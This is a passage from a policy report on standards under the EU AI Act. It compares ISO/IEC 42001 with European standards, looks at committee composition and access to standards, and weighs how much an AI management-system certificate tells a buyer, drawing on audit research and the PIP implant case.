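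ISO can write standards that suit regulation, as it has for medical devices. It wrote ISO 13485 for regulatory purposes, and ISO 14971 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as the AI Act does. SC 42 could write a similar standard for AI, but it would need agreement among countries that mostly have no law like the AI Act, whereas medical device regulators around the world had long asked manufacturers for similar things. A second edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is less likely to help, because its general concept of risk comes from the template that ISO's management system standards share.

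### Where international standards are useful

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, analysed the international standards in JTC 21's early work plan and drew on that analysis in its 2024 brief. JRC did not reject international standards across the board. Its opinion depends on the subject:

| Subject | What the JRC brief says about ISO and IEC work |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Takes a "very different approach" to the aims and definition of risk |
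| Data | Leaves out several aspects, including measures tailored to risks for individuals |
| Transparency | A planned ISO/IEC classification could be a solid foundation if it covers risks to people |
| Robustness | Covers some techniques for certain types of AI, which European standards can build on |
| Cybersecurity | Existing controls suit the underlying IT; material on threats specific to AI is mostly guidance |
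| Quality management | ISO/IEC 42001 has different objectives, but some of its clauses are worth reusing |
| Conformity assessment | ISO's general standards on the subject provide a basis |

International standards are most useful for mainly technical questions, such as how to protect a server or what information to record about a model. Servers need protection for much the same reasons in the EU and Japan. International standards are less useful for deciding whose interests come first, which risk management requires.

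SC 42 could turn the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 into requirements. The company that ranks applicants would then have to carry out an assessment, but it might still treat 100 wrongly rejected applicants as an expected loss of €10,000.

The 2024 brief also notes that existing international standards don't address many modern AI systems, such as those based on generative AI. SC 42 has published more standards since, but European committees face the same difficulty. If the CV-reading component relies on a language model, the company can't draw on decades of experience with such products from either international or European standards.

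The JRC expected European standards to contain most of the general requirements and to refer to international standards for further detail. Under this plan, a provider could, for example, use an ISO method to test robustness, while the European standard would determine what the test had to show.

### The trade argument

The best legal argument for international standards is based on the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The agreement requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. A code annexed to it contains a similar rule for standards bodies.

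The EU has lost a case over this rule. It had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. After Peru complained, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU in 2002.

A similar complaint about EN 18286 would be much harder to win. In the sardines case, Peru had to show that the international standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve the EU's aims, which included protecting consumers from confusion. A country defending ISO/IEC 42001 would have to show that the standard effectively protects health, safety and fundamental rights, even though it lets each company decide how much risk to accept. The code for standards bodies also expressly allows them not to use an international standard if it gives insufficient protection.

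It is also doubtful whether the agreement applies. It covers goods, and the ranking company sells its software over the internet, which is arguably a service. It defines a standard as a document about products and related processes, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is about organisations. The argument that the agreement applies is stronger for AI in toys or medical devices.

Article 40(3) of the AI Act expresses the same preference with a condition. People who take part in standardisation must take existing international AI standards into account if these are consistent with the EU's values, fundamental rights and interests. They must also seek to promote investment and strengthen global cooperation. Both supporters and opponents of international standards can therefore cite the Act. The European Commission has followed both the preference and the condition. It says that European standardisation relies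 "preferably on international standards", and that new standards are for cases where the international ones don't fit the Act.

Industry argues that differing standards add costs without improving products. Orgalim's *From delay to delivery* (2025), a position paper from the European technology industries, calls a high degree of international alignment critically important for Europe's competitiveness. The paper covers standards for all kinds of products and recommends improving the European system rather than replacing it.

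One audit for many markets would indeed save money. Suppose the ranking company also sells its software in four countries outside the EU, and customers in each want an outside audit of its management system. If each country had its own standard, and each audit took 8.5 auditor days, the company would need

4 × 8.5 = 34 auditor days

With a single ISO/IEC 42001 audit that all four accept, the company needs 8.5 days and saves 25.5. Adding the EU to the list would save no further audit days, because under the Act recruitment software goes through internal control, which requires no outside audit. Any saving would have to come from the company's internal work. But whatever standard the Commission had cited, the Act would still require most of that work, such as reporting serious incidents and showing how the software meets Articles 9 to 15.

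A common standard could save more for products that need a notified body, because the notified body and the certification body would check many of the same procedures, perhaps in a single visit. The notified body would still have to examine the product's technical documentation.

### Would it have been faster?

If the Commission had accepted ISO/IEC 42001, providers might have had a presumption of conformity years earlier, and legislators would have had one less reason to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

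This argument has weakened. The duties for recruitment software don't start until December 2027, and the European standard for Article 17 arrived more than a year before that. The remaining delays concern Articles 9 to 15, which have no finished international substitute. ISO/IEC 23894 contains no requirements, and ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, was still a draft in June 2026.

To save time, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures at their meeting of 14 to 16 October 2025 that let JTC 21 skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry (see Section 3). They also asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC announced that the standards should be available by the end of 2026. Most now seem unlikely to meet that date, since the three drafts with known publication dates are due between January and May 2027.

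The boards said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms. The working groups still see each draft for final comments, and the enquiry remains open to everyone. But the drafting group consists of experts who were already active in the committee and whose employers could afford to let them take part, so it is unlikely to reassure anyone who already thought the committee unbalanced.

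Skipping the formal vote matters most when a draft only just passes its enquiry. If EN 18286 had narrowly passed instead of failing, CEN and CENELEC could have published it and left the 1,288 comments for the next edition. The Commission could still have refused to cite it, but it would have assessed whether the text fitted the Act, and many of the comments may have been about the text's quality instead.

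### Fundamental rights and political control

Product standards usually deal with questions that engineers can answer, such as how hot the surface of a toaster may get. Standards under the AI Act are also meant to help protect people from discrimination. In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, Galvagna argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) conceded in a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that including fundamental rights in product safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

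This is a good objection to leaving decisions about rights to standards committees, but it applies to CEN and CENELEC as well as to ISO. It is a reason to prefer European standards only if someone in the EU can correct what the committees produce.

The Commission has several ways to do this. It decides what to request, and seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard. Even after it cites one, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

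The Court of Justice expects the Commission to use these powers. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and emphasised that the Commission must monitor their development in detail and check the results. The Commission accepts this duty but says that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard complies with the law.

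As with a European standard, the Commission could refuse to cite an international one, but it could do much less to improve the text beforehand. SC 42 doesn't draft standards at the Commission's request, and most of its members represent countries outside the EU. If they later changed the definition of fairness, for example, the EU could only keep citing the old edition or write its own standard.

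Consumer groups and trade unions would also have less influence. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the four organisations with a special status in European standardisation still have difficulty contributing to international standards. The EU pays for much of their work at European level. The consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and the European Trade Union Confederation receives €366,000. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and prEN 18228. These organisations could continue their work at ISO, but they would have less support there.

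On balance, the case against replacing the European standards is convincing for risk management and quality management, but much weaker for technical methods. If JTC 21 wrote its own method for measuring robustness when a good ISO method already existed, providers would have more work and applicants would gain nothing.

### Who sits on the European committee

How much the European process protects the public depends partly on who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Almost a quarter of these 78 worked for US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society accounted for 9% of the members.

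The Commission gave the Ombudsman a rather different picture. According to a survey launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The two results may be easier to reconcile than they look. The organisation's count leaves 65 members who represent neither companies nor consultancies. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent in the survey, the second group would have grown to

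65 + 24 = 89 of 143, or 62%

Nobody outside the committee can check whether this happened. CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about each other. The public therefore cannot tell whether a consultant works for a consumer group or a large AI company.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

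The Commission replied that such rules would not suit standardisation, because members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under that requirement, companies that sell AI systems could no longer take part, and the committee would lose people who know how to build them. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but the organisation had mostly asked for them to be disclosed, and the objection does not apply to disclosure.

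The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the case for public access to finished standards does not extend to drafts and minutes. The European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court had not decided this question. The Commission's argument is weak once a standard has been cited, because the minutes could then help people understand why a standard with legal effect is worded as it is.

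The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society more. The Commission doesn't have to follow her suggestions for more openness, and she has no power over CEN and CENELEC because they are private associations.

New legislation may achieve more. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), Adach of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, writes that the Commission's October proposal for a new regulation on European standardisation includes new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. KAN (2025) had already welcomed plans for a guaranteed minimum level of participation and stronger voting rights for groups such as workers and consumers. Parliament and the member states still have to agree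 on the text, so it will probably come too late for most of the standards now in preparation.

### Who may read the standards

Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards. The Estonian edition of EN ISO/IEC 42001 costs €32.24. That is a small sum for a company, but someone following references between standards may have to buy several.

In 2018, two non-governmental organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards on toys. The Commission refused, and the case reached the Court of Justice. On 5 March 2024, the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people must be able to know the law.

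CECE's *Malamud/Right to Know CJEU Judgment*, a summary by the construction equipment industry, reports that CEN welcomed the ruling because it did not challenge copyright protection for harmonised standards in general. People can now read eligible standards through portals run by the national bodies and the Commission, according to Commission slides of March 2025 in the register of the Council of the EU.

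The Commission has now cited EN 18286, so under the ruling a rejected applicant should be able to read it for free. She has no such right to EN ISO/IEC 42001, even though the ranking company advertises its certification to the same text. The ruling will cover the draft standards for Articles 9 to 15 only once the Commission cites them.

On 27 September 2024, the Commission decided to grant access to standards belonging to ISO and the IEC. The two organisations brought an action on 6 December asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, according to *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (2025) in the Official Journal of the EU.

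According to the English notice, the Official Journal of the EU's *Case T-631/24* (2025), ISO and the IEC argue that the Commission should have consulted them before granting access. They also argue that it failed to examine whether there is an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, as distinct from harmonised ones, and whether disclosure could harm international relations. No judgment appears to have become public by early December 2026.

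The strongest point in their favour is that an ISO standard serves users in countries where EU law doesn't apply. If the Commission has to make the European edition free to read, sales of the identical ISO text could fall worldwide. But when the EU gives an ISO text legal effect, people in the EU, including the rejected applicant, have as much interest in reading it as any other harmonised standard, whether a European committee or SC 42 wrote it.

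The earlier case *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* supports a similar conclusion. It concerned EU tobacco law, which requires manufacturers to measure cigarette emissions with ISO methods. According to the article *Is it really all about the money*, the Court held that ISO standards which EU legislation makes mandatory bind the public only if they have been published in the Official Journal.

The outcome of the case could affect how much international material European committees use. If ISO and the IEC lose, they may become reluctant to let CEN adopt their standards for use in EU law. If they win because the Commission failed to consult them, the Commission can consult them and take the same decision again. If the court decides that international standards deserve more protection than harmonised ones, the Commission may have to avoid citing standards that depend on texts the public can't read.

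The logging standard could be the first under the AI Act to raise this problem, because its draft requires ISO/IEC 24970. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, an applicant who wants to know what the ranking software must record about her will need to read both documents, and she may have to pay for ISO/IEC 24970.

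## How far a certificate supports a claim that an AI system is safe

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no legal effect under the AI Act, but it can still be evidence. In April 2028, a city council that is thinking of buying the ranking company's new model asks whether the software is safe for applicants, meaning that it doesn't cause an unacceptable amount of harm, including discrimination. The company sends its certificate in reply.

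### Four claims

The company could be claiming any of these things:

- It has a process for managing the risks of its AI.
- It follows that process.
- The process finds risks and reduces them.
- The ranking software is acceptably safe for the council's use.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A company can have a test procedure that nobody uses. It can run its fairness test before every release and still miss the harm to disabled applicants, because the test only compares women and men. A process that usually works can also fail for one customer. If the company tested its software on applications for office jobs, the results tell the council little about how the software would rank applicants for bus driver jobs.

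| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the certificate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a process | Policies, procedures and assigned roles | Strong evidence within the scope, because auditors read the documents |
| The company follows it | Records, interviews and observation over time | Moderate evidence, because auditors checked a sample on a few days |
| The process finds and reduces risks | Faults caught before release; error rates before and after a correction | Weak evidence, because auditors look at the company's own evaluations but rarely repeat them |
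| The software is acceptably safe for the council | Error rates for the version on offer; a trial with the council's recruiters; a justified limit | Almost none |

The certificate provides some evidence of results, because the auditors ask whether the company has met its objectives, but the company sets those objectives. The certificate doesn't support conclusions about the software itself. In this case, the auditors couldn't have assessed the new model, because they finished their work in June 2027, before it existed.

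### The certificate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Safety cases are common in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries. Britain made them compulsory for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

The author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. The author should also state the remaining doubts, so that a reader can see where the argument is weakest. The ranking company's main claim could be:

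> Version 5.0 of the ranking software is acceptably safe for ranking applicants for office jobs at the city council, provided that recruiters follow the instructions.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled applicants are at little extra risk of wrongful rejection | In the January 2028 test, the rates were 11% for disabled applicants and 10% for others | The real gap could exceed the limit of one percentage point, because the sample was small |
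| Recruiters can notice and correct wrong scores | In a test, 12 recruiters found 31 of 36 wrong scores | They knew there were errors to find, and the council's recruiters won't |
| The company will notice if the results get worse | Ten employers have sent usable monitoring data | The council has not yet agreed to send any |
| The company's records are reliable | The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the audit reports and a log of all tests | The auditors have not visited since the company built this model |

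The certificate supports the last claim in the table. Without it, the council would have to check the company's records another way, perhaps by asking for the raw test results. There would be no case without the January test. The company also has to explain why a gap of one percentage point is acceptable, which the certificate doesn't address.

A safety case, like any other document, can fail to show that a system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The council should therefore ask someone who gains nothing from the sale, such as a statistician or a disability organisation, to look for flaws in the company's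 argument.

### What research on older standards found

There seems to be no study yet of whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces harm from AI. The standard is three years old, so few companies, if any, have completed a full certification cycle. The closest evidence is about older standards for worker safety, quality and the environment, which also rely on documented processes and outside audits.

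#### Worker safety

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and ISO 45001 builds on it. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that became certified already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To account for this earlier difference, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to job transfers or restrictions by 24%.

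A buyer who only wants a safe supplier benefits from certification whether the supplier was already safer beforehand or improved because of it. A government that wants fewer injuries benefits only from the improvement, because certifying workplaces that were already safe doesn't prevent any injuries.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification, in a sample of 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger in companies with complex operations and in those where a fault in one part quickly affects others. If the same is true of AI, certification may improve safety more at a company that runs dozens of connected systems than at the ranking company.

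Spanish data are less encouraging. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, compared 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 uncertified ones:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified companies | Uncertified companies |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant in this comparison, and certified firms had the higher average rate. This is weak evidence that certification is dangerous, because the figures are averages of each company's own rate, which small firms can distort. A single death in a certified firm with five employees counts as 200 deaths per 1,000 employees, which adds about 0.1 to the average for all 1,898 firms.

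Certification alone explained 0.1% or less of the variation in accident rates. Certification was more common in dangerous sectors such as construction and metalworking, perhaps because companies there are under more pressure to look safe. Within construction, certified companies had fewer minor accidents (105 per 1,000 employees, compared with 186), but they were also larger, and larger companies tend to have fewer minor accidents anyway.

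The Spanish survey covered a single period, so it can't show whether companies improved after certification. The American study by Viswanathan and colleagues is better evidence on that question. The Spanish results give buyers reason for caution, because a certified supplier may not be safer than average if the riskiest companies have the most reason to seek a certificate.

#### Quality

ISO 9001 is about quality, so any effect on injuries would be a side effect. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

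Together with the 20% reduction under OHSAS 18001, this suggests that a management system mainly improves the outcomes the company chooses as its objectives. If the ranking company's AI objectives were faster releases and fewer crashes, its certificate would be a poor reason to expect fairer scores.

#### The environment

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air law, of which 151 held ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules. The average was 11.4% for certified facilities and 12.5% for the others, a difference of only about four days a year.

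However, facilities choose whether to apply, and those with middling compliance records were the most likely to apply. Potoski and Prakash modelled this choice, accounted for earlier violations, inspections and other factors, and estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. Other statistical models also pointed to an improvement. But most of the 25 days come from the adjustment, so the real effect could be much smaller if the model is wrong about why facilities apply.

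#### Certification without change

Some companies seek a certificate mainly to improve their image and change little about how they work, which researchers call symbolic adoption. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues report that many studies of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 emphasise that a standard's effect depends largely on how a company implements it, especially on whether managers and employees are involved. They suggest symbolic adoption as a possible reason for the weak results in Spain, but their survey did not measure it. They also call external audits "often ambiguous and unreliable". If so, auditors may not notice when adoption is only symbolic.

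The council could ask the ranking company which releases it has delayed or changed because of an impact assessment. If there are none after several years, probably nobody uses the results, though the software may be good enough not to have needed changes.

#### What carries over to AI

The mechanism could work for AI too, since a company that has to look for risks regularly will probably find some it would otherwise have missed. But the effect would probably be smaller than the 20% reduction in injuries. Injured workers know they were hurt, and their absence costs the employer money, whereas wrongly rejected applicants usually don't know about the error, and it costs the company that ranked them nothing. Worker safety also has decades of experience and known remedies such as machine guards, while methods for measuring and reducing bias are newer and less reliable.

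### When the client pays the auditor

The ranking company chose its certification body and pays it. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives an idea of how much this arrangement can distort an audit. Factories there with high pollution potential must hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the regulator. The written rules were strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence.

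Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator and 473 factories. Half of the factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
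- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollutant was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they looked plausible. Audits often sold for less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors had probably not taken them. The reforms reduced false reports by 80%. The same auditors reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

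Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, they can't say how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 have the same reason to please their clients, but they work under closer supervision. Accreditation bodies review their work, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets audit times, which makes it harder to sell an audit for less than it costs. Their auditors therefore probably fabricate results less often than the auditors in Gujarat did. Leniency is harder to rule out because an impact assessment can't be checked by repeating a measurement, as a chimney's emissions can. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether an assessment is thorough enough, so an auditor who wants to keep a client can approve a doubtful one without lying.

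A similar reform would be possible for AI. An accreditation body could send a second audit team, at short notice, to a random fifth of certified companies and publish how often the two teams disagreed. Buyers would then have a measure of how reliable the audits are, even without random assignment and central payment.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. French authorities discovered this in 2010. PIP's notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland, and the implants carried the CE marking.

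The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) describes TÜV as the body PIP appointed to audit its quality system. The German court's questions in Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) show that TÜV's tasks also included examining the product's design and carrying out surveillance. TÜV could find the design and procedures in order while the factory filled the implants with something other than what the design specified.

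Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that the company wasn't using an approved silicone. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body.

The Court held that the law at the time did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or study the manufacturer's business records. But when there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect the people who use the devices. National law determines whether those people can claim compensation from a notified body, but it must not treat such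 claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

National courts had already disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon found in 2013 that it was, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had heard PIP cases found that it was not, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In 2021, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that TÜV should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Two years later, the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). France's highest civil court held in 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should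 have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025).

EU rules on medical device audits have also changed. Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung* reproduces a set of recitals that call for a stronger link between reviewing a manufacturer's quality system and reviewing its technical documentation, and that address how to organise unannounced audits. The current Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product, while the AI Act does not require unannounced visits.

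The legal part of *Schmitt* carries over to AI only where a notified body is involved, as with the caller software in Section 5. A firm that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 has no role under the AI Act, so a rejected applicant would need a basis in national law to claim compensation from it.

An auditor who relies on a company's procedures and test reports should compare them with records that the company has less reason to falsify. The ranking company says it ran its full fairness test before each of its last 40 releases. If its cloud provider's invoices show enough computing time for only 12 tests, the auditors have found a discrepancy like the missing gel. They should also check that the model on the customers' servers is the one the company tested, which they can do easily by comparing the files' digital fingerprints.

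PIP is an extreme case because the company committed fraud. An honest company is more likely to mislead its auditors by accident, for example by showing them a test report for an earlier version of the system, but the same checks would reveal this too.

### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Suppose half of the companies that apply for certification are well run and half are badly run. Of the well-run ones, 90% obtain a certificate, and so do 70% of the badly run ones. Among 200 applicants, 90 well-run companies and 70 badly run ones are then certified:

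Share of certified companies that are well run = 90 ÷ (90 + 70) ≈ 56%

The certificate should raise the council's estimate of the chance that the ranking company is well run from 50% to 56%.

These figures are invented, because certification bodies don't have to publish the real ones. A pass rate as high as 70% for badly run companies is plausible because a company can choose when to apply and, before the auditors decide, can correct the problems they find.

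A refusal would be more informative than a certificate. Of the 40 companies that fail, only 10 are well run, so a refusal lowers the chance that a company is well run from 50% to 25%. But companies don't advertise refusals, and a buyer can't tell a company that failed from one that never applied.

The value of a certificate depends mainly on how many badly run companies the auditors turn away:

| Well-run companies that pass | Badly run companies that pass | Chance that a certified company is well run |
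|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 56% |
| 100% | 70% | 59% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |

To raise the share of certified companies that are well run from 56% to 75%, auditors would have to refuse most of the badly run ones. Passing every well-run company would barely raise it. To refuse more badly run companies, auditors would need more time, records that they select themselves, and the freedom to lose a client. A second audit by a different team would raise the share from 56% to 62%, but only if that team didn't repeat the first team's mistakes.

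The mix of applicants also matters. If 80% of applicants were well run, 84% of certified companies would be too, but mainly because most applicants were well run to begin with. That figure would fall if every large customer began to demand a certificate, because more badly run companies would then apply.

A well-run company can still sell a harmful product. Suppose 80% of well-run companies and 50% of badly run ones have software that is acceptably safe. Without a certificate, the chance that the software is safe is 65%. With one, it is

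0.56 × 0.80 + 0.44 × 0.50 ≈ 0.67

or 67%. Now suppose the council sees the result of a good fairness test instead, one that 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass. The chance rises from 65% to 89%.

### The case for certifying processes

Defenders of management standards can reply that a test result is only as good as the process behind it. If the ranking company doesn't know which version it tested, or whether the test CVs were also in the training data, the result is worthless. The company might also have repeated the test until it passed. An unsafe system that passes a test 20% of the time has a high chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts:

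1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Reporting only the successful attempt would make the council's 89% misleading. A company with a sound management system records every attempt, so an auditor can ask to see the records of those that failed.

The product also changes. If the ranking company retrains its model every quarter, it will release 12 versions during a three-year certificate. A test of one version provides little evidence about the next, whereas an audited process applies to all of them. Fixed tests also become outdated. A threshold that only the best recruitment software could meet in 2028 may be easy to meet in 2030, and a public set of test CVs loses its value once developers train their models on it.

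The point about records is convincing, but it shows only that a certificate and a test together are more useful than a test alone, not that the certificate can replace the test. The argument about thresholds is weaker, because a limit can have an expiry date. The council could cap the gap in wrongful rejections at one percentage point in its tender and review the figure before the next one. Even if the limit became outdated, a public limit would still be more useful to a buyer than one that only the company knows.

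### Evidence about the product

Buyers need comparable test results, and some standards for producing them exist. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, describes how to measure and compare the performance of machine-learning systems that sort cases into classes. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers how to reduce unwanted bias. Neither contains a pass mark for recruitment software. The European standards on bias and accuracy are unfinished.

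New York City already requires a product test for hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there may use automated tools for certain hiring and promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men,

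impact ratio = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The law sets no minimum ratio, and it covers sex, race and ethnicity but not disability or age. The figure also does not show whether the rejected women were qualified. An applicant or a competitor can still read the figure and ask questions based on it, but the scope line of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give them enough information to do that.

A product certificate for the ranking software would need fixed requirements to test against, but recruitment software has no generally accepted set. A private certifier can write its own requirements, but the buyer then has to judge whether they are strict enough. Product certification would also need a rule for updates, such as requiring a new test whenever the company retrains the model.

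Researchers could study the effects of OHSAS 18001 and ISO 14001 because American authorities had recorded injuries and violations for years, regardless of who held a certificate. There is no comparable record of what happens after AI systems are sold. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor depend heavily on press reports, so they contain few harms that the victims don't notice. The serious incident reports that the AI Act requires may not fill this gap, because the authorities don't have to publish them.

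Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people used the system. If the ranking company reported 40 confirmed errors in 600,000 applications and a competitor reported 10 in 50,000, the competitor's reported error rate would be three times as high. The competitor might have looked harder for errors, so the council should also ask both companies how they search for them.

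## Applying these standards to general-purpose AI models

The ranking company's CV-reading component uses a language model from a much larger developer. The same model can write software, translate contracts and answer medical questions, so it counts as a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act. The ranking company has the duties described so far as the provider of a high-risk system, while the developer has separate duties under Articles 53 and 55 as the provider of the model.

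Under Article 53, the developer must draw up technical documentation, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can affect society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, test them adversarially (by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

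*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 do not cover all of these duties. A developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still has to show separately how it meets Articles 53 and 55. The developer's compliance also does not relieve the ranking company of its own duties. If the documentation warns that the model often misreads scanned CVs, for example, the ranking company still has to test how this affects its own applicants.

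### The Code of Practice and harmonised standards

Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the Code, the Commission endorsed it, and developers can choose whether to sign. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A signatory can rely on the Code, but adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Following a cited harmonised standard would have a stronger effect, because it would create a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission calls "unique to harmonised standards". Suppose the AI Office doubts that a developer has tested its model's hacking abilities thoroughly enough. If the developer had followed a cited standard, the Office would have to show why that was insufficient, whereas a developer that had followed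 the Code would have to persuade the Office that its tests satisfied Article 55. The difference may be small in practice, since the Commission could hardly fault a developer for doing exactly what a Commission-endorsed code describes.

Article 40 expressly extends the presumption of conformity to the duties of model providers. The legislators evidently knew how to write a presumption for a provider's duties, which supports the literal reading in Section 6 that the presumption does not cover Article 17. Under Article 41, in the text published by Springlex (2024), common specifications could give model providers the same presumption.

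As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have requested harmonised standards for these duties. Its June 2025 request covers only high-risk systems. *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 gave higher priority to enforcing the rules for general-purpose models than to codes of practice.

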